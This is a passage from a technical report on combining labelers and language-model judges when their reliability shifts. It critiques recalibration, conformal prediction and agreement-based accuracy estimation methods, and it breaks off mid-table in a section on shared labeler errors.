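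The figures after recalibration are implausibly good, though. A log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench means the aggregator typically gives the right answer a probability of 98%, yet the same votes pick the right answer on only 74% of pairs before recalibration. Even the plain share of judges who vote for an answer goes from 70.4% accuracy to 100%. Applying an increasing function to that share can only move the cutoff for choosing an answer, which can't fix a majority that errs in both directions.

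The most likely explanation is that the right answer is coded the same way for every pair. A map with a constant term can then learn to give that code a high probability regardless of the votes. Very flexible maps reached a loss of 0.001 on every benchmark, the lowest possible when probabilities are capped at 0.999. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration data, but memorising would not help on the held-out pairs.

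Temperature scaling treats both answers alike, so it can't benefit from such a coding. With all judges, it gives a log loss of 0.545 on JudgeBench and 0.229 on RewardBench. The best three judges have lower losses, 0.501 and 0.200, without any recalibration. So on these two benchmarks, keeping only the best judges works better when we compare figures that a coding problem can't affect, which is the opposite of Li's conclusion.

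The theoretical argument for keeping everyone is sound but narrow. Suppose a predictor knows the exact probability of each label for every possible pattern of votes. Giving it another judge's vote can't raise its expected log loss, because it can ignore the vote. In terms of entropy, for a panel $S$ inside a larger panel $T$,

$$H(Y\mid X_T)\le H(Y\mid X_S).$$

Li states this for conditionally independent judges, but the inequality also holds for dependent ones. The assumption of exact knowledge is harder to meet. Thirty-eight judges can produce about 275 billion vote patterns, so any real aggregator has to simplify, and with a simplified aggregator extra judges can hurt. Suppose we add a judge with an accuracy of 0.7 to one with an accuracy of 0.9, and count the weaker judge three times because it gives the same vote under three different prompts. The log-odds vote gives the better judge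 a weight of 2.20 and the three copies a total of 2.54, so the copies always win and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Recalibrating the combined score with an increasing map can't repair this, because the map would have to reverse the order of the two vote patterns in which the judges disagree.

The argument also depends on the predictor's probabilities being correct for the items it is applied to. Random splits guarantee this, so Li's main experiments don't test shift. One appendix does, by fitting the recalibration on easy items and testing it on hard ones, and the reverse. Platt scaling reduced the log loss from 4.92 to 0.075 when fitted on hard items and tested on easy ones, but only from 3.49 to 0.49 in the other direction. This difference is plausible, since an aggregator fitted only on easy items isn't trained to be uncertain. But Platt scaling also has a constant term, so the possible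 coding problem affects these figures too. The appendix also doesn't compare the full panel with the best judges under this shift.

### A learned aggregator with distorted judges

A learned aggregator can include the recalibration of each judge in its own parameters. In the experiments of *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, ten language-model judges each scored an answer from 0 to 4 on one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness. One aggregator was a generalized additive model, which passes each judge's score through its own smooth curve and adds the results. The other was a small neural network. The targets came from a language model that played 14 personas, among them a professor, a child and a lawyer. These are the shares of variance in the targets ($R^2$) that each method explained on 2,000 answers:

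| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Linear regression on simple scores | 0.544 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The regression in the third row fits only the scale and intercept of a simple score, such as the ten judges' average, and doesn't weight the judges separately. More than half of the improvement over plain averaging therefore seems to come from getting the scale right, and less from learning which judges to trust. Noise in the targets also limited every method's performance. When the targets were the mean of all 14 personas instead of one persona chosen at random, the additive model reached 0.695.

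The researchers then distorted the judges' scales to imitate changes of prompt or model. Some distortions made the judges too harsh or too generous, and others made them avoid extreme scores, but all of them kept the answers in the same order. The $R^2$ of plain averaging fell by up to 40%, while that of the learned aggregators stayed roughly the same.

This result would show robustness to drift only if the researchers did not refit the aggregators after distorting the scores, and they don't report whether they did. They explain the result by saying that the learned models estimate a calibration function for each judge during training, which makes sense only if training included the distorted scores. In that case the result is nearly guaranteed, since a strictly increasing distortion does not reduce the accuracy of a model flexible enough to undo it. Two of the researchers, Faustino and Avalos,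 also wrote in an earlier post that any change to the set of judges means retraining the aggregator. They expected a retrained aggregator to learn to treat a bad judge's high scores as low ones.

A frozen aggregator would have no such protection. If every judge becomes half a point more generous, stretching their average from the 0–4 scale to the targets' 0–10 scale turns that shift into an error of 1.25 points. A frozen linear aggregator whose coefficients add up to 2.5 makes the same error. The experiment is good evidence that refitting works after the judges change, but not that an operator can skip refitting.

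Corrupting the training targets did more damage. With random noise in 30% of them, $R^2$ stayed above 0.50, because random errors tend to average out. When half of the targets came from personas that rated consistently too high or too low, or that compressed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8, $R^2$ fell below 0.40. In this case the aggregator learns to reproduce the distortion, which cannot be detected from the judges' scores.

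### Why a calibration map may not transfer

A labeler is calibrated for a particular population. Suppose half the source posts that get a score of 0.8 are short and half are long, and that 90% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones are violations. The score is calibrated, since 80% of these posts are violations. If 90% of the target posts with this score are long, only 72% are violations. This is covariate shift, and the calibration fails because posts with the same score differ in ways that a map based only on the score can't distinguish.

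Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, examined how often this happens to language-model judges that state the probability that an answer is correct. They also asked whether a simple warning sign, the "accuracy gap", works. This gap is the difference between the share of correct answers in the source and in the target. It depends on the answers, not the judge, so this report calls it a change in class proportions.

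The gap does carry some information. Write $\pi$ for the share of correct answers and $\mu$ for the judge's average recalibrated score. The average distance between stated and true probabilities can't be smaller than the distance between their averages, so if the two averages match on the source,

$$\text{calibration error}_t\;\ge\;|\pi_t-\mu_t|\;\ge\;|\pi_t-\pi_s|-|\mu_t-\mu_s|.$$

If the share of correct answers falls from 70% to 40% while the judge's average score falls only from 0.70 to 0.60, the calibration error is at least 0.2. If the average score also falls to 0.40, this lower bound is zero.

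But the calibration error can be large even when the gap is small. In their counterexample, a judge scores half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, and these scores are perfectly calibrated in the source. One target is identical to the source. The other reverses the labeler, as in the earlier example, so answers scored 0.75 are correct 25% of the time and answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time. Half the answers are correct in both targets, so the gap is zero in both, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 0.5 in the second.

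Unlabeled target data can't show whether recalibration transfers either. If every target answer gets the same score, the unlabeled data can look the same whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Any probability a method assigns is then off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

### What happened in 1,176 transfers

Small language models answered questions from eight domains, including math, reading comprehension, summarization and code. Afrin and Shihab fitted each recalibration map on 24 labeled answers from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. They measured the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). They ran 1,176 transfers across all judges and answer sets. The table covers the 448 main ones, which used eight open judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

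| Recalibration | Fitted on | Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature | One source domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt | One source domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Beta | One source domain | 0.368 | 34% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 target answers | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 target answers | 0.243 | 9% |

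Sixteen labels from the target helped more than 24 from another domain, so the failures of Platt scaling aren't due only to having too few labels. Its constant term probably contributed. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope $a$ was practically zero, so the map gave every answer about the same probability, the source's share of correct answers. Temperature scaling has no constant term, so it can't transfer that share to the target.

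Temperature scaling helped these judges mostly by removing their confidence. They were very overconfident and could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A high enough temperature moves every stated probability close to 0.5, and stating 0.5 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25. The best method in the table reaches 0.243, which is only slightly better.

Stronger judges are a better test of whether recalibration transfers, because a map from the wrong domain can do more harm to a judge that is already fairly well calibrated. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a score of 0.299 (lower is better). Platt scaling from another domain made them slightly worse on average and hurt in 55% of transfers, while using 16 target labels lowered the score to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in the study but well behind current models, started at 0.232. Platt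 scaling from another domain raised its score by 0.052, while fitting on target labels instead lowered it by 0.052.

The accuracy gap predicted harm poorly. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measurement noise may partly explain this, because a gap between two groups of 16 answers has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. The judge's own Brier score on the 16 target answers was a better predictor for both sets of answers.

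Afrin and Shihab also turned the lower bound into a statistical test that rejects a map when its target error must exceed a chosen tolerance. With the labels available, the test never rejected a map. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, it rejected 13% of the bad maps. If 16 target labels are available, they are therefore better used to fit a temperature.

Importance weighting gave a Brier score of 0.362, the same as plain Platt scaling. The code did work on a constructed example with overlapping populations and a relationship that Platt scaling can't represent, where weighting lowered the score from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real domains, a classifier separated source questions from target questions perfectly, and after clipping, the weights were nearly equal. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains didn't overlap in the features they used. This is plausible for math and code, but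 a word-based classifier trained on 40 texts can separate almost any two groups when it is tested only on the texts it was trained on. The correction for new class proportions did worse than no recalibration, so these shifts weren't pure label shift either.

### When a map does carry over

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had more success with a smaller change. Five systems answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and they treated GPT-5's labels of the answers as true. They used isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function, to map a cheap judge's scores to these labels on one system's answers. For each of the other systems, they then collected a few labels and tested whether the average difference between label and recalibrated score was zero.

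The map passed this test for a near-copy of the first system, a stronger model, and a system with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose answers were on average 0.31 worse than the recalibrated scores implied. The procedure is then to fit a new map or report no score for that system.

This test checks $\pi_t-\mu_t$, the same quantity used in the bound above, so it also misses errors that cancel out. In the counterexample with reversed scores, the errors are +0.5 for half the answers and −0.5 for the other half, so they average to zero and the map passes. That is acceptable if only each system's average quality matters. A platform that acts on individual posts needs to compare labels with scores separately at high and low scores, which takes more labels.

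### Prediction sets under changed traffic

An aggregator can also express doubt by returning a set of labels, which may contain "violation", "innocent", or both. *Conformal prediction* builds such sets with a coverage guarantee. For a 90% target, it measures how badly the true label of each labeled source item fits the labeler's score, then finds the level of misfit that 90% of these true labels stay below. A new item's set contains every label whose misfit is below that level. The set includes the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as new items come from the same distribution as the source.

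Changed traffic breaks that condition. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, a companion to the audit, restore the guarantee for cases where the traffic consists of known groups whose shares change. The method has four steps:

1. Count the groups in unlabeled samples of source and target traffic.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each group's share in both. A group might make up 8–12% of the source and 25–35% of the target.
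3. Turn these into a range for the group's importance weight, here from $25/12\approx2.1$ to $35/8\approx4.4$.
4. Include a label in the set if *any* combination of weights within the ranges would include it. The check is quick, because it only needs the end of each range that favors inclusion.

The true label is then in the set with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-\delta-\tau-\kappa,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal coverage and $\delta$ is the chance that some interval misses the true share. The other two terms measure what the group counts can't capture: $\tau$ is the change in inputs within the groups, and $\kappa$ is the change in label probabilities for a given input. Unlabeled data can't put an upper limit on either. A labeled sample can show that their sum is above zero, but not that it is small.

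Shihab and Afrin tested the method with the eight small judges from the audit, at 90% nominal coverage. In one set of 336 transfers they changed only the group shares, and in another they moved between tasks. "Failures" are transfers with measured coverage below 90%.

| Shift | Method | Coverage | Average labels per set | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares only | Standard, 90% | 95.4% | 1.65 | 44 |
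| Group shares only | CS-WCP | 97.3% | 1.74 | 13 |
| Group shares only | Standard, 92.5% | 97.1% | 1.74 | 16 |
| Between tasks | Standard, 90% | 88.2% | 1.61 | 128 |
| Between tasks | CS-WCP | 96.2% | 1.87 | 48 |
| Between tasks | Standard, 98% | 97.1% | 1.88 | 31 |

CS-WCP greatly reduces the failures, but so does the standard method with a stricter nominal level. The stricter standard method does about as well on the first kind of shift and better on the second, with sets of nearly the same size. The advantage of CS-WCP is that the group counts determine how conservative it is, whereas an operator using the standard method without target labels wouldn't know whether to choose a nominal level of 92.5% or 98%.

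The sets are also too large to be very useful. With two possible labels, an average of 1.87 labels per set means most items get both. A rule that ignored the item and included each label at random 96.2% of the time would have the same coverage and average 1.92 labels. Shihab and Afrin prove that if label probabilities can change without restriction, any method that guarantees 90% coverage must average at least 1.8 labels. Better judges would give smaller sets when only the traffic changes, but they can't lower that minimum.

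## Estimating reliability without true labels as it drifts

True labels are often months old by the time an operator uses them, but agreement between labelers can always be measured on current data, for example by counting how often the keyword rule and the language model gave the same answer on this morning's posts. The Dawid-Skene model turns such counts into accuracies by repeated estimation. For two classes, a direct formula also gives the accuracies, and it takes little enough computation to rerun after every post, so it suits labelers whose reliability keeps changing.

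### Accuracy from three agreement rates

With answers $a_i$ and true labels $y$ coded as $+1$ or $-1$, as before, the product $a_iy$ is $+1$ when labeler $i$ is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is $2p_i-1$. That is 0.8 for an accuracy of 0.9 and zero for guessing. If we multiply two votes, the true label cancels because $y^2=1$:

$$E[a_1a_2]=E[(a_1y)(a_2y)]=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

The last step assumes that errors are independent and that each labeler is equally accurate on both classes. The left side is the share of items on which the two labelers agree minus the share on which they disagree, so we can compute it without true labels.

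One pair is not enough. An average product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits two labelers who are both right 85% of the time. A third labeler gives three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the average products are 0.48 for labelers 1 and 2, 0.16 for 1 and 3, and 0.12 for 2 and 3, which means that the pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of items. Then

$$2p_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{E[a_1a_2]\,E[a_1a_3]}{E[a_2a_3]}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.16}{0.12}}=0.8,$$

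so the first labeler's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.2 for the other two, whose accuracies are therefore 0.8 and 0.6. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, built a labeling system on this *triplet formula*. It estimated accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier systems that fit them step by step.

The square root also has a negative solution, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Ruling out this mirror solution requires an assumption, as it does with the Dawid-Skene model. Mazzetto and colleagues assume that every labeler is always better than chance. Fu and colleagues assume only that labelers are better than chance on average across the panel. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, need a stronger assumption because their method uses only each labeler's average agreement with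 the rest of the panel. With three labelers, their condition requires a mean accuracy above 83%, so the example panel, with a mean of 77%, does not meet it.

Mazzetto and colleagues state the independence assumption but not the assumption of equal accuracy on both classes, which the product formula also needs. If three independent keyword rules each catch half of all violations and never flag an innocent post, and half the posts are violations, each rule is right 75% of the time, but the formula gives 85%. The rules agree on every innocent post, and this agreement raises the formula's estimate of their accuracy on all posts. A smaller accuracy gap between the classes causes little error. For the earlier labelers that flag 80% of violations and 10% of innocent posts, the formula gives 85.4% instead of 85%.

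Sampling noise is a bigger problem when some labelers are weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. With 1,000 items, each average product has a standard error of about 0.03. If the 0.12 in the example came out as 0.09 or 0.15, the first labeler's estimated accuracy would be 0.96 or 0.86. Larger panels have many triplets. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median over all of them, and found that using one random triplet per labeler lowered performance by 23.8 points on average. For each labeler, Mazzetto and colleagues use the two others whose votes are most strongly correlated. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that a triplet method reaches the best possible error, up to a constant. That error depends on the three most informative labelers and on the panel's average reliability.

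### How much of the past to use

If the labelers' accuracies change, an operator has to choose a window size $r$, the number of most recent items used to compute agreement. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one includes outdated items.

Outdated items can push an estimate outside the range of a labeler's old and new accuracies. Suppose three labelers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and then the last two swap accuracies. In a window that is half old and half new, the average pairwise products are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.16, and the formula gives accuracies of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7. The first labeler's accuracy was 0.9 throughout, but its estimated accuracy is 1.0, which makes its log-odds weight infinite.

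The earlier methods choose the window length from a known limit on the speed of drift. Bonald and Combes assume that no accuracy changes by more than $\sigma$ per item. They use a running average in which each new item gets weight $\beta$ and older items fade, so the effective window is about $1/\beta$ items long. The sampling error grows like $\sqrt\beta$ and the error from drift like $\sigma/\beta$. Balancing the two makes $\beta$ proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$ and the error proportional to $\sigma^{1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If labelers drift eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles.

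They tested this on ten simulated labelers whose error rates rose and fell between 0 and 50% about every 630 items. A $\beta$ of 0.03, which gives a memory of about 33 items, tracked the changes well. Fu and colleagues instead use a rolling window and limit how much the whole data distribution can change from one item to the next.

In practice, nobody knows $\sigma$, and no single value suits a stream that stays stable for months and then changes overnight. Setting $\sigma$ for the sudden change discards most of the useful data from the stable months.

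### A window that adjusts itself

Mazzetto and colleagues removed the need for a known drift rate. For each new item, their method works as follows:

1. Start with a window of one item.
2. Compute the average product of votes for every pair of labelers, once over the latest $r$ items and once over the latest $2r$.
3. Find the pair whose average differs most between the two windows. If that difference is small enough to be sampling noise, double the window and return to step 2.
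4. Otherwise stop and keep the window of $r$ items.
5. Apply the triplet formula to this window, turn the accuracies into log-odds weights, and take the weighted vote.

The cutoff in step 3 shrinks like $1/\sqrt r$. With three labelers and the settings in the paper's experiments, it is about $3.6/\sqrt r$, or 0.11 for a window of 1,024 items. The method never estimates the drift itself. If the older half of a window gives the same agreement rates as the newer half, up to noise, including it does little harm even if something has changed.

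The guarantee has the two parts one would expect. Let $\tau$ be the margin by which even the worst labeler beats one half, $n$ the number of labelers and $m$ the number of window sizes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated accuracy at time $t$ is within

$$\frac{C}{\tau^2}\,\min_r\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(nm/\delta)}{r}}+\sum_{k=t-r+1}^{t-1}\max_i\big|p_i(k)-p_i(k+1)\big|\right)$$

of the true one. The first term is the sampling error, which falls as the window grows. The second adds up the largest change in any labeler's accuracy from each item to the next. If one labeler fell from 0.9 to 0.6 a thousand items ago and nothing else changed, the second term is zero for windows of up to 1,000 items and 0.3 for longer ones. The minimum means that the method does about as well as someone who knew the drift and picked the best window, up to a constant.

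That constant is very large. With the experimental settings, a weakest accuracy of 0.6 and 5,000 items without any change, the full bound allows an error above 1,000 in a quantity between 0 and 1. The theorem gives the way the error scales, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

### Tests on simulated votes, video and images

The first test used 20,000 simulated items in blocks of 5,000, 10,000 and 5,000. In each block, a different labeler had an accuracy of 0.6 and the other two had 0.9. The method shortened its window after both changes and then estimated the accuracies well. The estimates fluctuated in the middle of blocks because each time the window doubled, it briefly included some items from before the change.

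This test can't show that better estimates lead to better labels. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the optimal weights are 2.20, 2.20 and 0.41, so the weak labeler decides the label only when the two strong ones disagree. A majority vote gives the same labels, and it is right on 91.8% of items in every block without any accuracy estimates.

In the more demanding video test, six labelers voted on whether each of 17,970 frames from a tennis broadcast showed a rally. Mazzetto and colleagues used both the original data and a version with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each frame of shuffling the labelers' names, which produces about 18 sudden changes. In both versions, the adaptive method did about as well as the best fixed window, which an operator couldn't have identified without labels. Long fixed windows did well on the original video, where a few labelers were reliable throughout, but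 lost accuracy when the names were shuffled. A window of one frame is equivalent to a majority vote because it gives every labeler the same weight. It did better than some other short windows, which produce noisy weights, but worse than a well-chosen longer one.

The fitted weights showed no sudden changes on the original video, so it had little drift of its own. The evidence for adaptation therefore comes from the artificial shuffling. The researchers also replaced each labeler's abstentions with random votes. Fu and colleagues found that the same replacement lowered their own system's performance by 25.6 points, so a method that handled abstentions properly might have done much better here.

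A third test comes closest to the earlier example of birds and bats. Six image classifiers, each trained to detect one attribute such as spots or the color white, sorted 20,000 animal pictures into two groups: horses and sheep, or giraffes and bobcats. Every 4,000 pictures, the common animal in each group became the rare one. These are the average accuracies:

| Past data used to set the weights | Accuracy |
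|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 60.6% |
| Latest 64 pictures | 59.2% |
| Latest 1,024 pictures | 62.3% |
| Latest 4,096 pictures | 59.3% |
| All past pictures | 55.5% |
| Adaptive window | 62.5% |

Weights fitted to all past data did 5 points worse than no weights. The adaptive window beat majority voting by 2 points, a modest gain for labelers this weak, and roughly tied with the best fixed window.

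### Changes that agreement reveals late or not at all

The method needs enough new items to distinguish a change from noise. In the simulated test, one average product drops from 0.64 to 0.16 when labelers swap accuracies, and the expected difference between windows reaches the cutoff after about 240 items. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If one labeler on a panel of three slips from an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.75, and the better of the other two has an accuracy of 0.9, detection takes about 8,000 items. Such a small change rarely alters the vote, though, so the delay may do little harm.

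A detection lag of hundreds of items is too long when a person tires during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked for this kind of decline in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small pictures into ten classes. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and only 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. But each session ended before an agreement-based method of this kind would have detected even a fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

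Labelers' accuracy can change without affecting how often they agree. Mazzetto and colleagues note that their analysis also covers changes in the right answer, provided that errors stay independent under the new definition. A policy rewrite can easily break that condition. If it reverses the correct label for 20% of posts, independently of the labelers' errors, and all three labelers keep applying the old policy, a labeler that was right 90% of the time is now right 74% of the time. The votes haven't changed, so the formula still gives 90%.

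The method is also limited to two classes. With three or more, two labelers can both be wrong and still disagree, so agreement can no longer be written as a simple product. Fu and colleagues suggest solving a separate yes-or-no problem for each class. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that this has no guarantee and that the answers can contradict each other, for example by assigning a post to two classes or to none.

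### Agreement-on-the-line

The stream methods use only agreement on recent items. When the data shifts once, from a labeled source to an unlabeled target, an operator can also compare agreement before and after the shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a regularity in neural networks that makes this comparison useful.

Earlier researchers had plotted the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy. On many benchmarks the points fall on a straight line once both axes are transformed with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Fitting that line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues plotted source agreement against target agreement for pairs of models, which takes none, and found nearly the same line:

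| Target | Fit of accuracy line ($R^2$) | Fit of agreement line ($R^2$) | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photos for ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Small pictures with added fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tumor tissue | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

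For a model with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line for the foggy pictures predicts a target accuracy of 88.3%, and the line fitted with true labels gives 87.4%. Predictions were off by at most 2 percentage points on average where the regularity held. When it failed, as on wildlife camera and tumor tissue images, the agreement points also scattered, so an operator can tell from the scatter that the prediction is unreliable.

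The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. They differed in slope or height for random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers and other older methods, so the result doesn't cover a panel of keyword rules and people.

Later tests narrowed it further. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined models that all start from one large pretrained model and receive only light additional training. The models can differ in the random starting values of their last layer, in the order of the training data, or in which part of the data they see. The table gives the average error of the predicted performance, as a percentage of the true value:

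| What differs between models | Corrupted pictures | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of last layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Part of training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

When only the data order or the data subset differed, the models agreed on the target almost as often as on the source even though their accuracy had fallen, so the predicted accuracies were too high. Even the best choice was off by 12 to 15% on two of the four tasks. Comparing models built on different pretrained language models also worked on language tasks. The results are weak evidence about current language-model judges because all of these models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, are several generations old, and the main experiments trained them for the task, whereas developers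 usually only prompt judges.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither line holds under every shift. It describes a counterexample in which splitting images by how blue they are changes how common certain features are and breaks the relationship between agreement and accuracy.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to create the necessary disagreement. To estimate one model's accuracy, they train several others and count the items on which most of them disagree with it. If the others make the same mistakes, this count is too low and the accuracy estimate too high. The method therefore gives each suspected error a new label, trains a new set of models partly on those labels, and repeats. On the wildlife cameras, one version of the method cut the estimation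 error by at least 70% compared with existing methods. The method still requires that wherever the first model is wrong, the new models are either right or vary in their answers, and nobody can check this without labels.

### Disagreement and joint error

A simple identity shows what disagreement leaves out. In a yes-or-no task, two labelers disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, and they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their average error rate is therefore

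$$\text{average error}=\tfrac12\,P(\text{they disagree})+P(\text{both are wrong}).$$

The same split holds for a whole panel if one draws two labelers at random according to their weights. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, apply this split to weighted votes under shift. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the error of weighted averages of predictors. Unlabeled target items are enough to measure the disagreement, $d_t$, but not the joint error, $e_t$.

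Suppose two labelers on a binary task have error rates of 10% and 20%. Their average error of 15% equals half the rate at which they disagree plus the rate at which both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 26% of items and are both wrong on 2%, which gives $13\%+2\%=15\%$. If the second labeler is also wrong wherever the first one is, they disagree on only 10% and are both wrong on 10%, which gives $5\%+10\%=15\%$. A disagreement rate of 10% alone is consistent with any average error from 5% to 95%. The triplet formula resolves this by assuming that errors are independent, so that the labelers' accuracies determine how often both are wrong. When labelers share errors, the formula overestimates their accuracy.

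Germain and colleagues instead bound the target's joint error by the source's. In its simplest form, their theorem is

$$\text{average target error}\;\le\;\tfrac12d_t+\beta\,e_s+\eta,$$

where $e_s$ is the joint error on the source, $\beta$ is the largest ratio of target to source probability for any combination of input and label, and $\eta$ allows for target items that the source doesn't cover. Suppose random pairs from a panel disagree on 26% of target items, are both wrong on 2% of source items, no combination is more than three times as common in the target, and the source covers everything. The average labeler's target error is then at most $13\%+6\%=19\%$.

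A weighted vote can have up to twice the error of its average labeler, which would be 38% here. A tighter bound that also uses disagreement among the labelers lowers this to about 20%. $\beta$ is hard to estimate because it involves labels. An operator can estimate it under covariate shift, where it is the largest importance weight, and under label shift, where it is the largest ratio of class proportions. If the correct labels may have changed in any way, $\beta$ is unknown.

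An earlier bound from the same group starts with the source error, then adds the change in disagreement between source and target and a term that one can estimate only with labels from both. In the policy example, disagreement doesn't change, so that term must account for the whole rise in error. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) later tightened the bound.

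### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Garg and colleagues, whose 2022 paper supplied the earlier case that fits both covariate and label shift, proved that this difficulty is general. The argument runs as follows:

1. Grant the operator perfect knowledge of the labeled source, $p_s(x,y)$, and of the target inputs, $p_t(x)$. Collecting more unlabeled data then adds nothing.
2. A labeler's target accuracy is the average, over target inputs, of the probability that its answer is right. This depends on $p_t(x)$, which the operator knows, and on $p_t(y\mid x)$, which the operator doesn't.
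3. The source determines $p_s(y\mid x)$. Without an assumption about the shift, nothing connects this to $p_t(y\mid x)$.
4. Suppose two versions of $p_t(y\mid x)$ remain possible. Consider a labeler that answers "violation" wherever the first version makes violations more likely than the second does, and "innocent" everywhere else. Its accuracy is higher under the first version, and the data can't show which version is true.
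5. An operator can therefore estimate the accuracy of *every* possible labeler only if the assumptions leave a single version of $p_t(y\mid x)$. But someone who knows that version also knows the best label for each input. Estimating accuracy in general is as hard as finding the optimal labeler.

In the earlier example with a warning word, a labeler that flags every post has an accuracy of 80% under label shift and 61% under covariate shift. A rule that flags only posts with the word is right 80% of the time under both. So the theorem doesn't rule out a correct estimate for a particular labeler, but the operator can't tell from the data that it is correct.

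Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence*, finds the confidence level below which the share of source items equals the model's source error. It then predicts that the target error equals the share of target items below that level. If a model errs on 10% of source items and 25% of target items fall below the cutoff, the predicted error is 25%. In their experiments, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. A policy rewrite is one example, because it can change the error without changing any confidence score.

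Operators therefore need to choose the assumption that suits their case. Independence is more believable for a keyword rule and a human reviewer than for two versions of one language model. Operators can partly test independence if they have four labelers. With three, some set of three accuracies nearly always fits the three pairwise agreement rates. With four, there are six rates but only four accuracies, so the fit can be bad, which suggests that the labelers are not independent.

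### What a small labeled target sample adds

A handful of target labels rules out the mirror solution. Fu and colleagues note that knowing whether one labeler is better or worse than chance determines the same for all the others. If that labeler's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1, checking it against five labels gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

A somewhat larger sample can measure the joint error, and the identity above shows that the labels are most useful on items where the two labelers agree. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so true labels for those items add nothing to an estimate of the average error. For the independent pair with error rates of 10% and 20%, suppose there are enough unlabeled items to estimate the disagreement rate precisely. A hundred true labels on random target items then give the average error with a standard error of 2.5 percentage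 points. A hundred labels on items where the two agree reduce that to 1.2 points, which would take over 400 random labels.

Labels on disagreements show which labeler is more accurate. The first labeler is right on 18 of the 26 disagreements per hundred items and the second on 8, so their accuracies differ by 10 percentage points. An operator needs these labels to set weights, but needs labels on items where the panel agrees to find out whether the panel can be trusted at all.

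*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) uses a sample with true labels from experts to estimate how reliable each labeler is on each item. Every labeler then labels the whole sample, and a simple classifier learns to predict whether a labeler will be correct, given the labeler's overall accuracy and how uncertain the item is. This avoids counting errors separately in every region of the input space.

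Such a sample describes the target only as it was on the day the sample was drawn. Updating weights continuously as true labels arrive is a separate problem, but an operator with a small budget can use agreement to decide when to buy the next batch. A failed stopping test is a good reason to buy one, and so is a policy rewrite, even if agreement hasn't changed.

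## Errors that labelers share

Rising agreement can hide a fall in accuracy. Suppose three labelers are each right on 90% of source items, with independent errors. In the target, 80% of items are like those in the source, but the other 20% fall in a blind spot where all three labelers are wrong, for example because a new community uses an ordinary word as an insult. Each labeler's accuracy drops to $0.8\times0.9=72\%$. But two labelers who are both wrong agree with each other, so the average product of two votes rises from 0.64 to

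$$0.8\times0.64+0.2\times1=0.712.$$

The triplet formula takes the square root, 0.844, and converts it into an accuracy of 92%.

| | Source | Target, calculated from agreement | Target, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
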